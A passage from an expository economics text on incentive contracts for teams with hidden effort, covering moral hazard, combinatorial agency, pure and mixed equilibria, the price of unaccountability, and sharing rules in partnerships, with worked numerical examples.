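# Incentive contracts for teams with hidden effort: pure and mixed strategies

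## The contracting problem and its vocabulary

An incentive contract for a team is a promise of payment from the owner of a project to the people or firms whose work determines its outcome. It is hard to design when the owner sees only the result. Pay can then depend on success or failure but not on who worked, so each member of the team has a reason to leave the work to the others. Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams. It belongs to contract theory, the branch of economics that studies agreements between parties who have different information.

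A packet of data crossing the internet, for example, passes through routers that belong to different operators, and forwarding it carefully uses each operator's bandwidth and computation. The sender usually learns only whether the packet arrived. In *Hidden-Action in Multi-Hop Routing* (2005), Feldman, Chuang and colleagues pointed out that even a monitoring system that located the failure might not show whether the operator was negligent, because congestion or interference can also lose packets. An operator can therefore give other people's packets low priority, or drop them, and blame network conditions.

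Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2006), in *Combinatorial Agency*, add two examples. In one, a job runs on many shared servers, whose owners each give it an unknown fraction of their processing power. In the other, a firm hands related pieces of a public-relations campaign to several subcontractors. They count effort as hidden if nobody can measure it precisely, if measuring it costs too much, or if a court would not enforce a contract that mentions it. In the last case, the principal may know who slacked and still be unable to base pay on it.

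### Rewards, shares and payoffs

The owner of the project is the principal, and the people or firms who do the work are the agents, numbered 1 to n. Agent i either works, at a personal cost of c_i, or shirks, at no cost. The agents choose at the same time. In the network example, each operator makes choices such as the quality of its hardware before any packet moves.

If S is the set of agents who work, the principal's expected reward is f(S), where f is called the reward function. The reward is an expectation because the outcome also depends on luck. In the simplest case, the project either succeeds or fails, and f(S) is the value of success times the probability of success when exactly the agents in S work. The expected reward never falls when more agents work. Agent i's marginal contribution to a set S of other agents who work is f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S), the increase in expected reward when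 i joins them.

A contract gives each agent i a share α_i of the reward. The payoffs follow directly:

- an agent who works gets α_i f(S) − c_i;
- an agent who shirks gets α_i f(S);
- the principal gets (1 − Σα_i) f(S), where the sum runs over all the agents.

The difficulty is that an agent with a positive share collects it even when shirking, as long as the others make the project succeed. The share therefore motivates the agent only to the extent that the agent's own work changes the reward. The payoffs add up to f(S) minus the costs of those who work, a total that economists call the welfare. For a given set of workers, the shares determine how the welfare is divided but don't change its size.

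When a project can only succeed or fail, the principal loses nothing by paying in shares of the reward, as Feldman (2025) explains in the survey *Combinatorial Contract Design*. Failure brings in no money, so a share of the reward is equivalent to a bonus for success.

Under limited liability, the principal can pay agents but never fine them, so no α_i is negative. An agent whose project fails receives nothing and owes nothing. Every agent is therefore willing to sign, because they can sign and then shirk without losing anything.

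The standard model also assumes that everyone cares only about expected money and knows the reward function, all the costs and all the shares, so only effort is hidden. Researchers still use this set-up and vary one part at a time. For example, *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the choice between working and shirking but lets the principal know more than the agents about the project's chances of success.

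### Complements, substitutes and two wider classes

One agent's work can make another's more or less valuable, depending on the project. Two simple projects are the extreme cases. In both, each agent has a subtask that succeeds with a low probability γ if the agent shirks and a higher probability δ if the agent works.

In an AND project every subtask must succeed, as when a packet has to pass every router on a single path. The probability of success is the product of the agents' individual probabilities. In an OR project one success is enough, as when the sender dispatches copies along parallel routes. The probability of success is then 1 minus the probability that every subtask fails. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan worked out both for two agents with γ = 1/4 and δ = 3/4:

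| Agents who work | AND: probability of success | OR: probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/16 | 7/16 |
| One | 3/16 | 13/16 |
| Both | 9/16 | 15/16 |

In the AND project, the first worker adds 2/16 and the second adds 6/16, because careful forwarding is worth little if the next operator on the path loses the packet. In the OR project, the first worker adds 6/16 and the second adds only 2/16, because the second mostly supplies a backup.

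Agents are complements, and the reward function is supermodular, if an agent's marginal contribution never falls as more of the others work. Formally, whenever T contains S and agent i is in neither, f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T) is at least f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S). Agents are substitutes, and the reward function is submodular, if the inequality is reversed. Every AND project has complements and every OR project has substitutes, whatever the values of γ and δ. An additive reward function, in which each agent adds a fixed amount regardless of who else works, satisfies both definitions.

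Many projects satisfy neither. Suppose three agents each have a subtask that succeeds if and only if they work, and the project succeeds if and only if a majority of the subtasks do. The first agent to work adds nothing to the probability of success, the second raises it from zero to one, and the third adds nothing.

Two wider classes contain the submodular functions and matter for the later theorems.

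- XOS rewards are those that one can write as the maximum of several additive functions. Imagine that a project can follow either of two plans, one that earns 10 for each of agents 1 and 2 who works and another that earns 10 if agent 3 works, and that the better plan counts. If agent 3 is already working, agent 1 alone adds nothing, but agent 1 adds 10 once agent 2 works too. The marginal contribution has risen, so this XOS function is not submodular.
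- Subadditive rewards are those for which f(S) + f(T) is always at least f(S ∪ T), so that two groups never earn more together than the sum of what each earns alone. Let any one or two of three agents earn 10 and all three earn 20. This function is subadditive but not XOS, because any additive function that reaches 20 for the trio must credit some pair with more than 10.

Both examples need a third agent. With two agents and no reward when nobody works, submodular, XOS and subadditive all mean that the pair earns no more than the sum of what each earns alone.

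### Pure and mixed equilibria

Since each agent's best choice depends on what the others do, a contract puts the agents in a game. The usual prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behavior in which no agent can gain by changing only their own action. In a pure Nash equilibrium, each agent either works or shirks with certainty. The share α_i times the agent's marginal contribution must be at least c_i for each agent who works and at most c_i for each agent who shirks.

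Every contract in this model has at least one pure equilibrium. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025) show this in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts*. Agents with no share shirk, so they can be set aside. For the rest, the proof uses the quantity f(S) minus the sum of c_i/α_i over the agents in S, where S is the set of agents who work. This quantity rises whenever one agent gains by switching between working and shirking. There are only finitely many sets of workers, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium.

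In a mixed Nash equilibrium, at least one agent randomizes. Agent i works with probability q_i, agents draw independently, and everyone judges outcomes by expected value. An agent randomizes only if working and shirking give the same expected payoff, since otherwise the agent would pick the better one. So for an agent who randomizes, α_i times the agent's *expected* marginal contribution must equal c_i.

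The AND project in the table shows how one contract can have several equilibria. Suppose each agent's cost of working is 1 and the principal promises each a bonus of 4 on success. If the other agent works, working raises an agent's expected bonus by 4 × 6/16 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost. If the other agent shirks, working raises it by only 0.5, which is less than the cost. Both working is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both shirking. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each agent works with probability 1/2, because the expected gain from working is then halfway between 0.5 and 1.5, which equals the cost. The project succeeds with probability 9/16 if both work, 1/16 if both shirk, and 1/4 in the mixed equilibrium. The bonuses do not determine which equilibrium the agents play.

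By convention, the principal picks the equilibrium and suggests it to the agents. A full description of a contract therefore includes both the shares and an equilibrium that goes with them. A *pure contract* pairs the shares with a pure equilibrium, and a *mixed contract* pairs them with a mixed one. The convention favors the principal, but it is easier to accept when the agents also prefer the suggested equilibrium. In the AND example they do, since each agent expects 1.25 if both work and 0.25 if both shirk. Even then, each agent has to trust the other to follow the suggestion. When Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan adopted the convention, they acknowledged that one could instead judge a contract by its worst equilibrium, or require that the wanted equilibrium be the only one.

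The phrase "mixed contract" invites a confusion. Here the pay is fixed and public, and the agents randomize their effort. A *random contract* is a different object, in which the principal draws the payments themselves by lot. Federico Cacciamani and colleagues introduced contracts of this kind in 2024. In their version, as Feldman describes it, the principal draws a recommended action for every agent, and the payments depend on which recommendation comes up. This brings in a second source of gain, so a result about random contracts says little about what agents' own randomizing can achieve under fixed pay. (Under fixed pay, a principal could also coordinate the agents through private advice, which leads to the broader notion of correlated equilibrium.)

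### Where the model comes from

The model in which agents work or shirk, and their choices determine the probability that a joint project succeeds, goes back to Winter's *Incentives and Discrimination* (working paper 2003; *American Economic Review* 2004). The paper is best known for showing that identical agents may need unequal pay. Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan generalized the model in 2006. They let the probability of success depend on exactly which agents work, and made choosing whom to motivate the main problem. They named the subject "combinatorial agency" because the number of possible teams doubles with each extra agent.

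In a follow-up, *Mixed Strategies in Combinatorial Agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan, 2010), the same three researchers allowed agents to randomize. Winter joined them for the journal version of the original paper, *Combinatorial agency* (Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, 2012).

The notation has changed since. The older papers keep the value of success, v, separate from its probability, t, and state pay as an amount of money:

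| Quantity | Newer papers | Older papers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward when the agents in S work | f(S) | v · t(S) |
| Agent i's pay | share α_i of the reward | p_i on success, with p_i = α_i · v |
| Agent i's marginal contribution | f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) | v · Δ_i, where Δ_i is the rise in t |
| Complements and substitutes | supermodular, submodular | increasing, decreasing returns to scale |

In the older papers, a project has some chance of success even if everyone shirks, so the principal earns something without paying anybody. Most of the newer papers set the reward from an idle team to 0, though Dütting, Li and colleagues allow it to be positive. This choice can affect the ratio between the profits of two contracts, because adding the same guaranteed income to both profits moves the ratio closer to 1.

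### Two agents and a reward of 200

The main question arises in a small example that Dütting, Ezra and colleagues adapted from the 2010 paper. There are two identical agents, and working costs each of them 1.

| Who works | Expected reward f(S) | Added by the last worker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – |
| One agent, either one | 180 | 180 |
| Both agents | 200 | 20 |

The agents are substitutes because one agent's work secures most of the reward and the second agent's adds little. These are the rewards of an OR project worth 202.5, in which an agent's subtask succeeds with probability 8/9 if the agent works and 0 if the agent shirks.

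The principal chooses the two shares and the equilibrium to suggest. In a pure contract, neither agent, one agent or both agents work. In a mixed contract, each agent can work with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so both may shirk at once, in which case the reward is 0. The question is whether any mixed contract leaves the principal more than every pure contract does, and if so, how much more. Because randomizing wastes some of the reward, there is reason to expect that none does.

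## Working out what hidden effort costs the principal

A designer can start by working out what the project would earn if everyone could see who worked and a court would enforce pay based on effort. This figure is easy to compute, and the project can't earn more than this under any contract when effort is hidden.

With observable effort, the principal offers agent i exactly c_i for working and nothing for shirking. The agent breaks even either way and, by convention, works when asked, though any small extra payment would make working strictly better. If the agents in S work, the principal's profit is f(S) minus their costs, which equals total welfare. The principal therefore chooses the team with the highest welfare and keeps all of it. Economists call this outcome the first best.

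In the two-agent example, the team brings in 180 if one agent works and 200 if both do, and effort costs 1 per working agent. If the principal can observe effort, its profit is 0 when neither agent works, 179 when one does and 198 when both do. The second agent adds 20 at a cost of 1, so both should work, and the benchmark profit is 198.

### Why randomizing cannot help when effort is observable

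Suppose the agents randomize, and let P(S) be the probability that exactly the agents in S work. The principal pays each agent who actually works their cost, so the expected profit is

Σ P(S) · [f(S) − Σ c_i],

where the outer sum runs over all possible teams S and the inner one over the agents in S. This is a weighted average of the profits from definite teams, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Babaioff and colleagues gave this argument in their 2010 paper on mixed strategies. If each agent in the example works with probability 0.9, for instance, both work 81% of the time and exactly one works 18% of the time. The expected profit is 0.81 × 198 + 0.18 × 179 = 192.6, which is less than 198. The proof doesn't require the agents to randomize independently, so a coordinated lottery over teams does no better.

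The proof assumes that the principal pays the same for an agent's effort whatever the others do. With hidden effort, the payment varies, because the share an agent needs depends on how much their work changes the reward, and so on how likely the others are to work. The profit from a mixture is then no longer an average of the profits from definite teams, so the proof doesn't rule out a mixture earning more than the best definite team.

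### Why hidden effort alone does not cause the loss

To get both agents in the example to work when effort is hidden, the principal promises each a 1/20 share of the reward. The second worker adds 20 to the reward, and 1/20 of that just covers the agent's cost of 1. But each agent gets 1/20 of the full 200, so each expects 10, or 9 more than the cost. An agent who shirked while the other worked would also get 9, which is 1/20 of 180. After paying both agents, the principal keeps 180. Motivating only one agent would leave 179, so the principal can earn at most 180 with a pure contract, 18 less than the 198 it would keep if it could observe effort.

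The principal can also charge each agent a signing fee of 9. The agent owes the fee whatever happens, so it doesn't affect the choice between working and shirking. Each agent still expects to break even and is willing to sign. The principal collects 180 from the project and 18 in fees, which restores the 198.

The same method works for any team S in which each member's work adds something to the reward. The principal sets shares that motivate the team and charges agent i a fee of α_i f(S) − c_i. The total profit is

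(1 − Σα_i) f(S) + Σ[α_i f(S) − c_i] = f(S) − Σc_i,

which is the profit with observable effort. The principal still can't see who worked.

The agents, however, can now lose money. In the example, an OR project worth 202.5 succeeds with probability 80/81 when both agents work. Each agent pays the fee of 9, spends 1 on effort and receives a bonus of 10.125 if the project succeeds. The agent therefore gains 0.125 with probability 80/81 and loses 10 otherwise. Limited liability rules out that loss. A risk-averse agent would also demand extra pay for bearing the risk, a separate cost to the principal that remains even when fines are legal.

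With risk-neutral agents, fees also remove any reason to randomize. Agents sign only if their expected payoff is at least zero, so the principal can't earn more than the expected welfare. By the averaging argument, a mixture's expected welfare is at most that of the best definite team, and the principal can earn all of that with a pure contract and fees. In this model, then, both the loss from hidden effort and any gain from mixing depend on limited liability. Babaioff and colleagues explain in a footnote to their 2012 paper that although their agents are risk-neutral, the first best is out of reach because the principal can't fine them.

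Limited liability does this damage because pay depends on a joint result. In *Anonymous Contracts*, Brüstle, Dütting and colleagues (2026) study a related model in which each agent has a separate task and the principal sees whether each task succeeds. An agent who shirks always fails, so the principal can pay only for success and set the payment at the agent's cost divided by the probability of succeeding with effort. If working costs 0.1 and succeeds half the time, the payment is 0.2. The agent's expected pay is then 0.1 for working and zero for shirking, so the principal keeps the whole surplus without fining anyone, even though effort is hidden.

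In Brüstle and colleagues' model, limited liability matters again if the principal has to treat successful agents alike. In an anonymous contract, the payment for a success depends only on how many agents succeeded. They prove that under limited liability, the best anonymous contract can fall short of the full surplus by a factor proportional to the number of agents when the agents' chances of success are very widely spread. If fines are possible and no two agents have the same chance of success, an anonymous contract can capture the full surplus.

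In an example with two agents, their chances of success are 1/2 and 1/4 if they work, their effort costs are 0.1 and 0.15, and each success is worth 1 to the principal. The principal charges 0.2 to an agent who succeeds alone and pays 1.4 to each agent if both succeed. When both work, the first agent expects 1/2 × (3/4 × −0.2 + 1/4 × 1.4) = 0.1, and the second expects 1/4 × (1/2 × −0.2 + 1/2 × 1.4) = 0.15. Both break even, and the principal keeps the full surplus of 0.5. Fining agents for succeeding alone would be hard to defend in practice, but the example shows how much limited liability restricts the principal.

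### The price of unaccountability

The price of unaccountability puts a number on the loss. It is the largest value, over all v, of this ratio:

(best profit with observable effort) / (best profit from a pure contract with hidden effort).

Babaioff and colleagues introduced the name in 2006 for a ratio of welfares, but in 2010 they used it for the ratio of profits, as here. The 2012 paper defines both under the name "price of unobservability". The welfare ratio never exceeds the profit ratio, because profit equals welfare when effort is observable and is at most welfare when effort is hidden, since no agent has a negative expected payoff.

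The definition takes the largest ratio because the loss depends on what success is worth. For a project that is worth very little, nobody works whether or not effort is hidden, so the ratio is 1. Babaioff and colleagues show that the largest ratio always occurs at a value where the principal is indifferent between two teams, so only finitely many values need to be checked.

In the running example, the probabilities of success are 0, 8/9 and 80/81 when zero, one and two agents work. If these stay fixed and v varies, a principal who can't observe effort is indifferent between motivating one agent and motivating both at v = 192.375, where either choice earns 170. With observable effort, the principal would earn 188 at the same v. The price of unaccountability is therefore 188/170, or about 1.106, slightly more than the 1.1 at the original v of 202.5.

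### Complements

AND projects behave very differently. In the earlier example, two agents each have an effort cost of 1, and the project succeeds with probability 9/16 if both work and 1/16 if both shirk. With observable effort, the principal earns 9v/16 − 2 if both work and v/16 if both shirk, so hiring both is worthwhile once v passes 4. With hidden effort, each agent needs a bonus of 8/3 on success, which raises the expected wage bill from 2 to 3 and the threshold for v from 4 to 6. Motivating just one agent is never the best choice in either case.

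| Value of success, v | Profit, observable effort | Profit, hidden effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 1.375 | 0.375 | 3.67 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 12 | 4.75 | 3.75 | 1.27 |

The ratio peaks at v = 6, where it is 11/3. When v is between 4 and 6, the principal loses because a team that should work stays idle. When v is above 6, both agents work, and the principal loses the 1 it pays them beyond their costs.

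For any number of identical agents, let t_k be the probability of success when k of them work. Babaioff and colleagues consider projects for which the best team jumps straight from nobody to everybody as v rises, both with observable and with hidden effort. For these, the price of unaccountability is 1 + t_(n−1)/t_0 − t_(n−1)/t_n. Every AND project with identical agents qualifies, and the formula becomes

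(δ/γ)^(n−1) + 1 − γ/δ.

With γ = 1/4 and δ = 3/4, this gives 11/3 for two agents, about 9.7 for three and almost 19,700 for ten. The price goes to infinity as the team grows, and also as γ falls toward 0 for a team of fixed size.

In the second of these limits, the ratio of the principal's earnings with observable effort to those with hidden effort is large, but the loss is small. With two agents, γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.99, the ratio peaks at about 100. At that peak, the principal earns about 0.0206 with observable effort and 0.0002 with hidden effort, a loss of about 0.02 on a project that costs 2 to carry out. The ratio is large because the principal earns almost nothing from an idle team. If γ is exactly 0, the principal loses nothing from hidden effort. The project then fails if any agent shirks, so no agent can collect a bonus by shirking.

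### Substitutes

When agents are substitutes, the price is at most a fixed multiple of the team's size. In the two-agent OR project with the same γ, δ and costs, it is only 19/13, or about 1.46. Babaioff and colleagues showed in 2006 that for two-agent OR projects with δ = 1 − γ, the welfare ratio never exceeds 2, however small γ gets. The 2012 paper proves that for n substitute agents with equal costs, the profit ratio is at most 2n.

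That paper also has an example in which the ratio is at least n/2, so the loss can grow with the team. An idle team succeeds with some small probability t_0, and each agent who works adds just under t_0 more. If effort costs each agent c and success is worth about 2c/t_0, the principal with hidden effort can do no better than leave everyone idle and earn about 2c. With observable effort, all n agents would work and the profit would be about (n + 2)c, which gives a ratio of about 6 for ten agents.

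Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, have a tighter limit for the newer version of the model, in which an idle team earns nothing. The price is then at most n, for all subadditive rewards and with unequal costs. The proof is short when agents can only work or shirk:

1. If only agent i has a share, i can't gain anything by shirking, because the reward would be 0. The principal can therefore motivate i alone and keep f({i}) − c_i.
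2. Take the team with the highest welfare. Because rewards are subadditive, the sum of f({i}) − c_i over its members is at least the team's welfare.
3. The team has at most n members, so one of them, working alone, earns the principal at least 1/n of that welfare.

No smaller limit is possible, even for additive rewards. Dütting and colleagues give an example in which each of n agents adds 1/n to the reward at a cost of 1/(2n). If all of them work, the welfare is 1/2. With hidden effort, each worker needs a share of 1/2. Two workers would take the entire reward, so the principal motivates only one and earns 1/(2n). Signing fees would restore the profit of 1/2 here too. With ten agents, though, the shares would add up to 5. The principal would collect 4.5 in fees and pay out five times the reward on success, so it would earn more if the project failed.

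### Where monitoring is worth most

Babaioff and colleagues conclude from these results that a principal has the most to gain from monitoring when agents are complements, because hidden effort can then eliminate nearly 100% of the profit. In an AND project, paying only some of the agents is a waste, so if the full team is too expensive, the principal motivates no one. In an OR project, the principal can motivate a single agent with a moderate bonus and still secure most of the reward.

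This conclusion is about proportions, and it can reverse when the cost is measured in money. In the two-agent AND project, hidden effort never costs the principal more than 1. In the two-agent OR project, it costs 7/6 at v = 6 and 13 once v passes about 103. Above that value, the principal wants both agents to work, but each one's work adds so little to the other's that each needs a bonus of 8 on success. The expected wage bill is then 15 for effort that costs 2. Hidden effort costs more in the OR project than in the AND project at every value above 8/3. A principal should compare a quote for a monitoring system with the difference between the two profits rather than with their ratio.

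### A first limit on the gain from mixing

The observable-effort benchmark also limits how much the principal can gain from randomized effort. Babaioff and colleagues prove that the price of purity, the largest ratio of the best mixed profit to the best pure profit, never exceeds the price of unaccountability. Both ratios have the best pure profit with hidden effort as their denominator, so it is enough to compare the numerators. In a mixed equilibrium, every agent's expected utility is at least zero because shirking takes no effort, so the principal's profit is at most the expected welfare. By the averaging argument, expected welfare is at most the best profit with observable effort. This bound holds at every value of v, so the inequality also holds between the largest ratios.

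The limit can be extremely loose. For the ten-agent AND project it is almost 19,700, but the true price of purity is 1, as it is for all complements. An agent whose colleagues might shirk has less effect on the outcome and so needs a larger bonus, and the project is less likely to succeed. In the two-agent version, the project succeeds with probability 1/4 in the mixed equilibrium with bonuses of 4. If success is worth 12, the principal earns (12 − 8)/4 = 1, compared with 3.75 under the best pure contract.

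In the running example, no mixed contract can earn more than 198. The best pure contract earns 180, so randomizing can add at most 18, or 10%.

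## Deciding who keeps the surplus

Signing fees recover the full surplus only if somebody outside the team collects them. When the agents own the project together, no outsider does, and whatever one agent pays goes to the others. Economists call such a team a partnership, and common examples are law firms, medical practices and workers' cooperatives. The partners' shares must add up to the whole output, whatever its size, a requirement known as budget balance.

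In the running example, suppose the two agents form a partnership and split the reward of 200 equally. A partner who shirks loses 10, half of the 20 that their work adds, and saves an effort cost of 1. Both therefore work, and together they keep the entire first-best surplus of 198. Both also work under the principal's best pure contract, so here the change of ownership only moves 180 from the principal to the agents.

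In other projects, ownership decides whether anyone works at all. Suppose a project either succeeds, with value v, or fails. Agent i works only if they earn at least c_i/Δ_i more from success than from failure, where Δ_i is how much i's work raises the probability of success. In a partnership, these differences in pay add up to v. All the partners can therefore work in equilibrium if and only if the sum of the c_i/Δ_i is at most v.

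In the two-agent AND project, each c_i/Δ_i is 8/3, so in a partnership that shares equally, both partners work whenever v is at least 16/3, or about 5.33. A principal leaves the same team idle until v reaches 6. At v = 5.5, the partners produce a surplus of 1.09, while the principal's idle team produces 0.34.

### Why full sharing fails when effort is continuous

The test above can be passed because a partner who shirks has to give up a whole block of work. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) studied partners who can reduce their effort slightly. Partner i chooses an effort a_i of any size at a cost c_i(a_i). The efforts alone determine the output x. A sharing rule gives partner i the amount s_i(x), and these amounts add up to x at every output. They may be negative, so limited liability does not apply in what follows.

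1. Efficient effort balances its cost against the whole gain in output, so ∂x/∂a_i = c_i′(a_i) for each partner.
2. A self-interested partner counts only their own share of the gain, and chooses effort so that s_i′(x) · ∂x/∂a_i = c_i′(a_i).
3. The two conditions agree only if s_i′(x) = 1. Every partner must receive the full value of an extra unit of output.
4. The slopes of the n shares would then add up to n. But the shares add up to x, so their slopes add up to 1. With two or more partners this is a contradiction.

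In *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's paper, Border (2004) calls this version a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules. A rule could instead cut payments sharply when output misses a target.

The full proof also covers such rules. Suppose one partner eases off and lowers output by a small amount ε. Nobody can tell which partner it was, so each partner's share has to fall by at least the effort cost that partner would have saved by easing off. At the efficient point, the last unit of output has an effort cost of one unit whoever produces it, so each partner would have saved about ε. The shares must therefore fall by about nε in total, while output has fallen by only ε.

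A two-partner example shows how much effort is lost when partners share output equally. Let output be a₁ + a₂, where aᵢ is partner i's effort and costs that partner aᵢ²/2. Efficient effort is 1 each, which gives an output of 2, costs of 1/2 each and a surplus of 1. Under an equal split, each partner receives half of every extra unit and so chooses an effort of 1/2. Output falls to 1 and the surplus falls to 3/4.

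Cutting pay sharply when output falls below 2 doesn't help. A partner who reduces effort from 1 to 0.9 saves effort worth 0.095. To deter both partners, their shares would have to fall by a total of 0.19, but the output they share falls by only 0.1.

In fact, no sharing rule beats the equal split if the partners choose definite efforts. When output falls by a small d, the two shares must together fall by at least (a₁ + a₂)d, or one partner would ease off. When output rises by d, they can rise by at most (a₁ + a₂)d, or one partner would work harder. The shares always change by exactly d in total, so the two efforts must add up to 1, and dividing that effort equally is the cheapest way to supply it. (If only one partner works, the surplus is at most 1/2.)

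Larger partnerships lose a larger share of their potential surplus. With n partners of this kind and equal shares, each chooses an effort of 1/n, so total output stays at 1 however many join. Ten partners could produce a surplus of 5 but produce only 0.95.

### An outsider who takes the output when the team fails

Holmstrom's remedy is to drop budget balance. The partners set the efficient output x* as a target and agree to this group penalty:

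- if x ≥ x*, partner i receives b_i;
- if x < x*, every partner receives nothing and an outsider takes the output.

Each partner's payment, b_i, must exceed that partner's cost of efficient effort, and the payments can't add up to more than the target output, x*. In the example, the target is 2 and each partner can receive 1. When both work, each nets 1/2 and the outsider takes nothing. A partner who eases off alone gets nothing, so neither gains by doing so.

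Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that a team needs an owner to watch the workers. Holmstrom's outsider only has to receive the forfeited output and doesn't watch anyone. Holmstrom concluded that firms that partly separate ownership from labor have an advantage over partnerships. Lenders could also be the outsider. In the lecture notes *Moral Hazard*, a firm owes its creditors the target output minus the bonuses, and hands over everything if it cannot pay.

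The outsider, however, profits when the team misses its target. Suppose that in the example the outsider secretly offers one partner slightly more than 1 to fall just short of the target. That partner gains, because the bribe exceeds the lost bonus of 1. The outsider receives the entire output, which is still almost 2, and keeps nearly 1 after paying the bribe. The other partner has done the work and gets nothing. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that the third party is itself subject to moral hazard. In their view, this explains why firms use such schemes less than active monitoring, even though the schemes would save the cost of supervision.

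One reply is to choose an outsider who has no dealings with the team. *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships* (Legros, 1989) mentions a charity as a possible recipient. A charity would gain as much from the team's failure as any other recipient, but it would have less opportunity to arrange that failure.

The outsider's interest in failure is hard to remove altogether, because the threat of a penalty depends on it. Once output has fallen short, all the partners would rather abandon the contract and share what there is, and a partner who expects this has little to fear from shirking. In *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, Rasmusen (1987) recounts Holmstrom's answer that an outsider with a claim to the output will refuse to renegotiate. That claim makes the penalty credible, but it also gives the outsider a reason to bribe a partner to shirk.

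The group penalty also has an equilibrium in which neither partner works. If each partner in the example expects the other to do nothing, reaching the target alone would cost 2 for a bonus of 1. In other equilibria the partners work unequally, with one partner's effort as high as 1.41 and the other's as low as 0.59.

A linear version of the scheme from the same lecture notes avoids this problem in the example. Each partner receives the whole output minus a fixed fee of 1. Each partner then keeps the full value of any extra effort they supply, whatever the other does, so an effort of 1 is always best and the equilibrium is unique. But at an output of 0 each partner would owe 1, which limited liability forbids. The outsider also gains whenever output falls, because after collecting the output and the fees and paying the partners, the outsider is left with 2 − x, which is a loss if the team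 beats its target.

Legros's more basic objection is that Holmstrom's argument implies partners should sign away part of their output, while the evidence on law firms suggests that partners generally share all of the profit. Either these firms accept a large loss, or their partners have other ways to motivate one another.

### Random punishment of risk-averse partners

Risk aversion usually makes incentives more expensive, but Rasmusen showed that it can help a partnership deter shirking. If output misses the target, a lottery redistributes money among the partners. The budget balances because no money leaves the team.

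He compares two lotteries. In the "scapegoat" contract, one partner drawn at random loses all their wealth to the others, who also divide the output. In the "massacre" contract, everyone but one randomly drawn partner loses their wealth, and the lucky one takes everything. Suppose three partners should produce 9 and receive 3 each, each has wealth of 6 to lose, and one of them shirks, so that output is only 6:

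| Rule when output is 6 | What each partner faces | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2 for certain | 2 |
| Scapegoat | −6 with probability 1/3, 6 with probability 2/3 | 2 |
| Massacre | −6 with probability 2/3, 18 with probability 1/3 | 2 |

A risk-neutral partner values the three rules equally, and shirks if that saves more than 1 in effort. A risk-averse partner fears the lotteries, especially the massacre, because its payoffs are twice as spread out as the scapegoat's. Rasmusen proves that lotteries of this kind can support efficient effort if the partners are risk-averse enough or have enough to lose. He also proves that among contracts that treat identical partners alike, the massacre works whenever any budget-balanced contract does.

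Nobody outside the team gains from failure under these contracts, but the partners might still renegotiate. After a bad result and before the draw, they would all prefer a fixed split to a lottery. Rasmusen suggests holding the draw automatically and immediately after the result, since the winners will then block any change. If the result comes some time after the work, the partners can draw lots in between. Only a partner who has shirked would object to this, because the others expect the lottery never to matter.

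The contracts also depend on output never falling short by accident. If bad luck could reduce output, a massacre contract would sometimes ruin partners who had all worked, and Rasmusen concedes that its superiority might then disappear. He also notes that his contracts can have other, inefficient equilibria.

### When the output clears somebody

Holmstrom's proof requires that every partner could have caused the same shortfall. Legros shows that full efficiency is possible when every shortfall rules out at least one partner. Suppose three partners produce 10 if all work, 7 if partner 1 or partner 2 shirks alone, and 5 if partner 3 does. An output of 7 doesn't reveal who shirked, but it rules out partner 3. The contract can make partners 1 and 2 each pay partner 3 a large fine when output is 7, and make partner 3 pay the others when output is 5. The money stays inside the partnership, and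 no one gains by shirking. *Mediated Partnerships* (Rahman and Obara, 2010) extends the identification of an innocent partner to teams that use a mediator.

If any one of the partners could have caused the shortfall, efficiency requires a further condition. Miller (1997) states it exactly in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*, drawing on Patrick Legros and Steven Matthews. Let a_i(y) be the effort by partner i that would produce output y if the others worked efficiently. Then, for every y, y minus the sum of the partners' costs c_i(a_i(y)) must not exceed the efficient surplus.

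The quadratic example fails this test at y = 1.9. Either partner can produce that output with an effort of 0.9, and 1.9 − 2 × 0.405 = 1.09, which is more than 1. If output is instead the smaller of the two efforts, the partnership passes. Efficient effort is then 1/2 each, because both partners must contribute to every extra unit, and an equal split gives each of them the incentive to choose that effort.

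Uncertain output can help, because it gives the partners more to infer from. Legros and Matsushima (1991) found the necessary and sufficient condition for efficient sharing in this case. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove a version of it in *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*. In their version, if each partner has a deviation and all these deviations would change the probabilities of the possible outputs in the same way, the partners' combined gain from them must not be positive.

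With many possible outputs, different partners' shirking usually affects the distribution of output differently, and efficient sharing is usually possible. It is harder when a project can only succeed or fail, because anyone's shirking just makes success less likely. The condition for efficient sharing then reduces to the earlier test that the c_i/Δ_i add up to at most v.

Legros and Matsushima also examined limits on what partners can lose and found that only the average limit matters, because a rich partner can pay a poor one a fixed sum in advance. This payment lets the poor partner face a larger fine without changing anyone's incentives. The distribution of limits among partners does matter if each partner must also expect to gain from joining.

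### Randomizing to expose a shirker

In the quadratic partnership, output is not random, and no partner can be identified as innocent when output falls short. Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and Nearly-Efficient Partnerships*, showed that many such partnerships can still get arbitrarily close to efficiency without an outsider if one partner occasionally chooses the wrong effort on purpose.

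In the example, partner 1 chooses an effort of 1 with probability 1 − ε and does nothing with probability ε. Partner 2 always chooses 1. Output is therefore either 2 or 1. The sharing rule has two parts:

- if x ≥ 1, partner 1 receives (x − 1)²/2 and partner 2 receives the rest;
- if x < 1, partner 2 pays a penalty k to partner 1, who also receives the output.

When partner 2 works, x − 1 equals partner 1's own effort, so partner 1's pay exactly covers the cost of any effort. Partner 1 nets zero at every effort level and is therefore willing to randomize.

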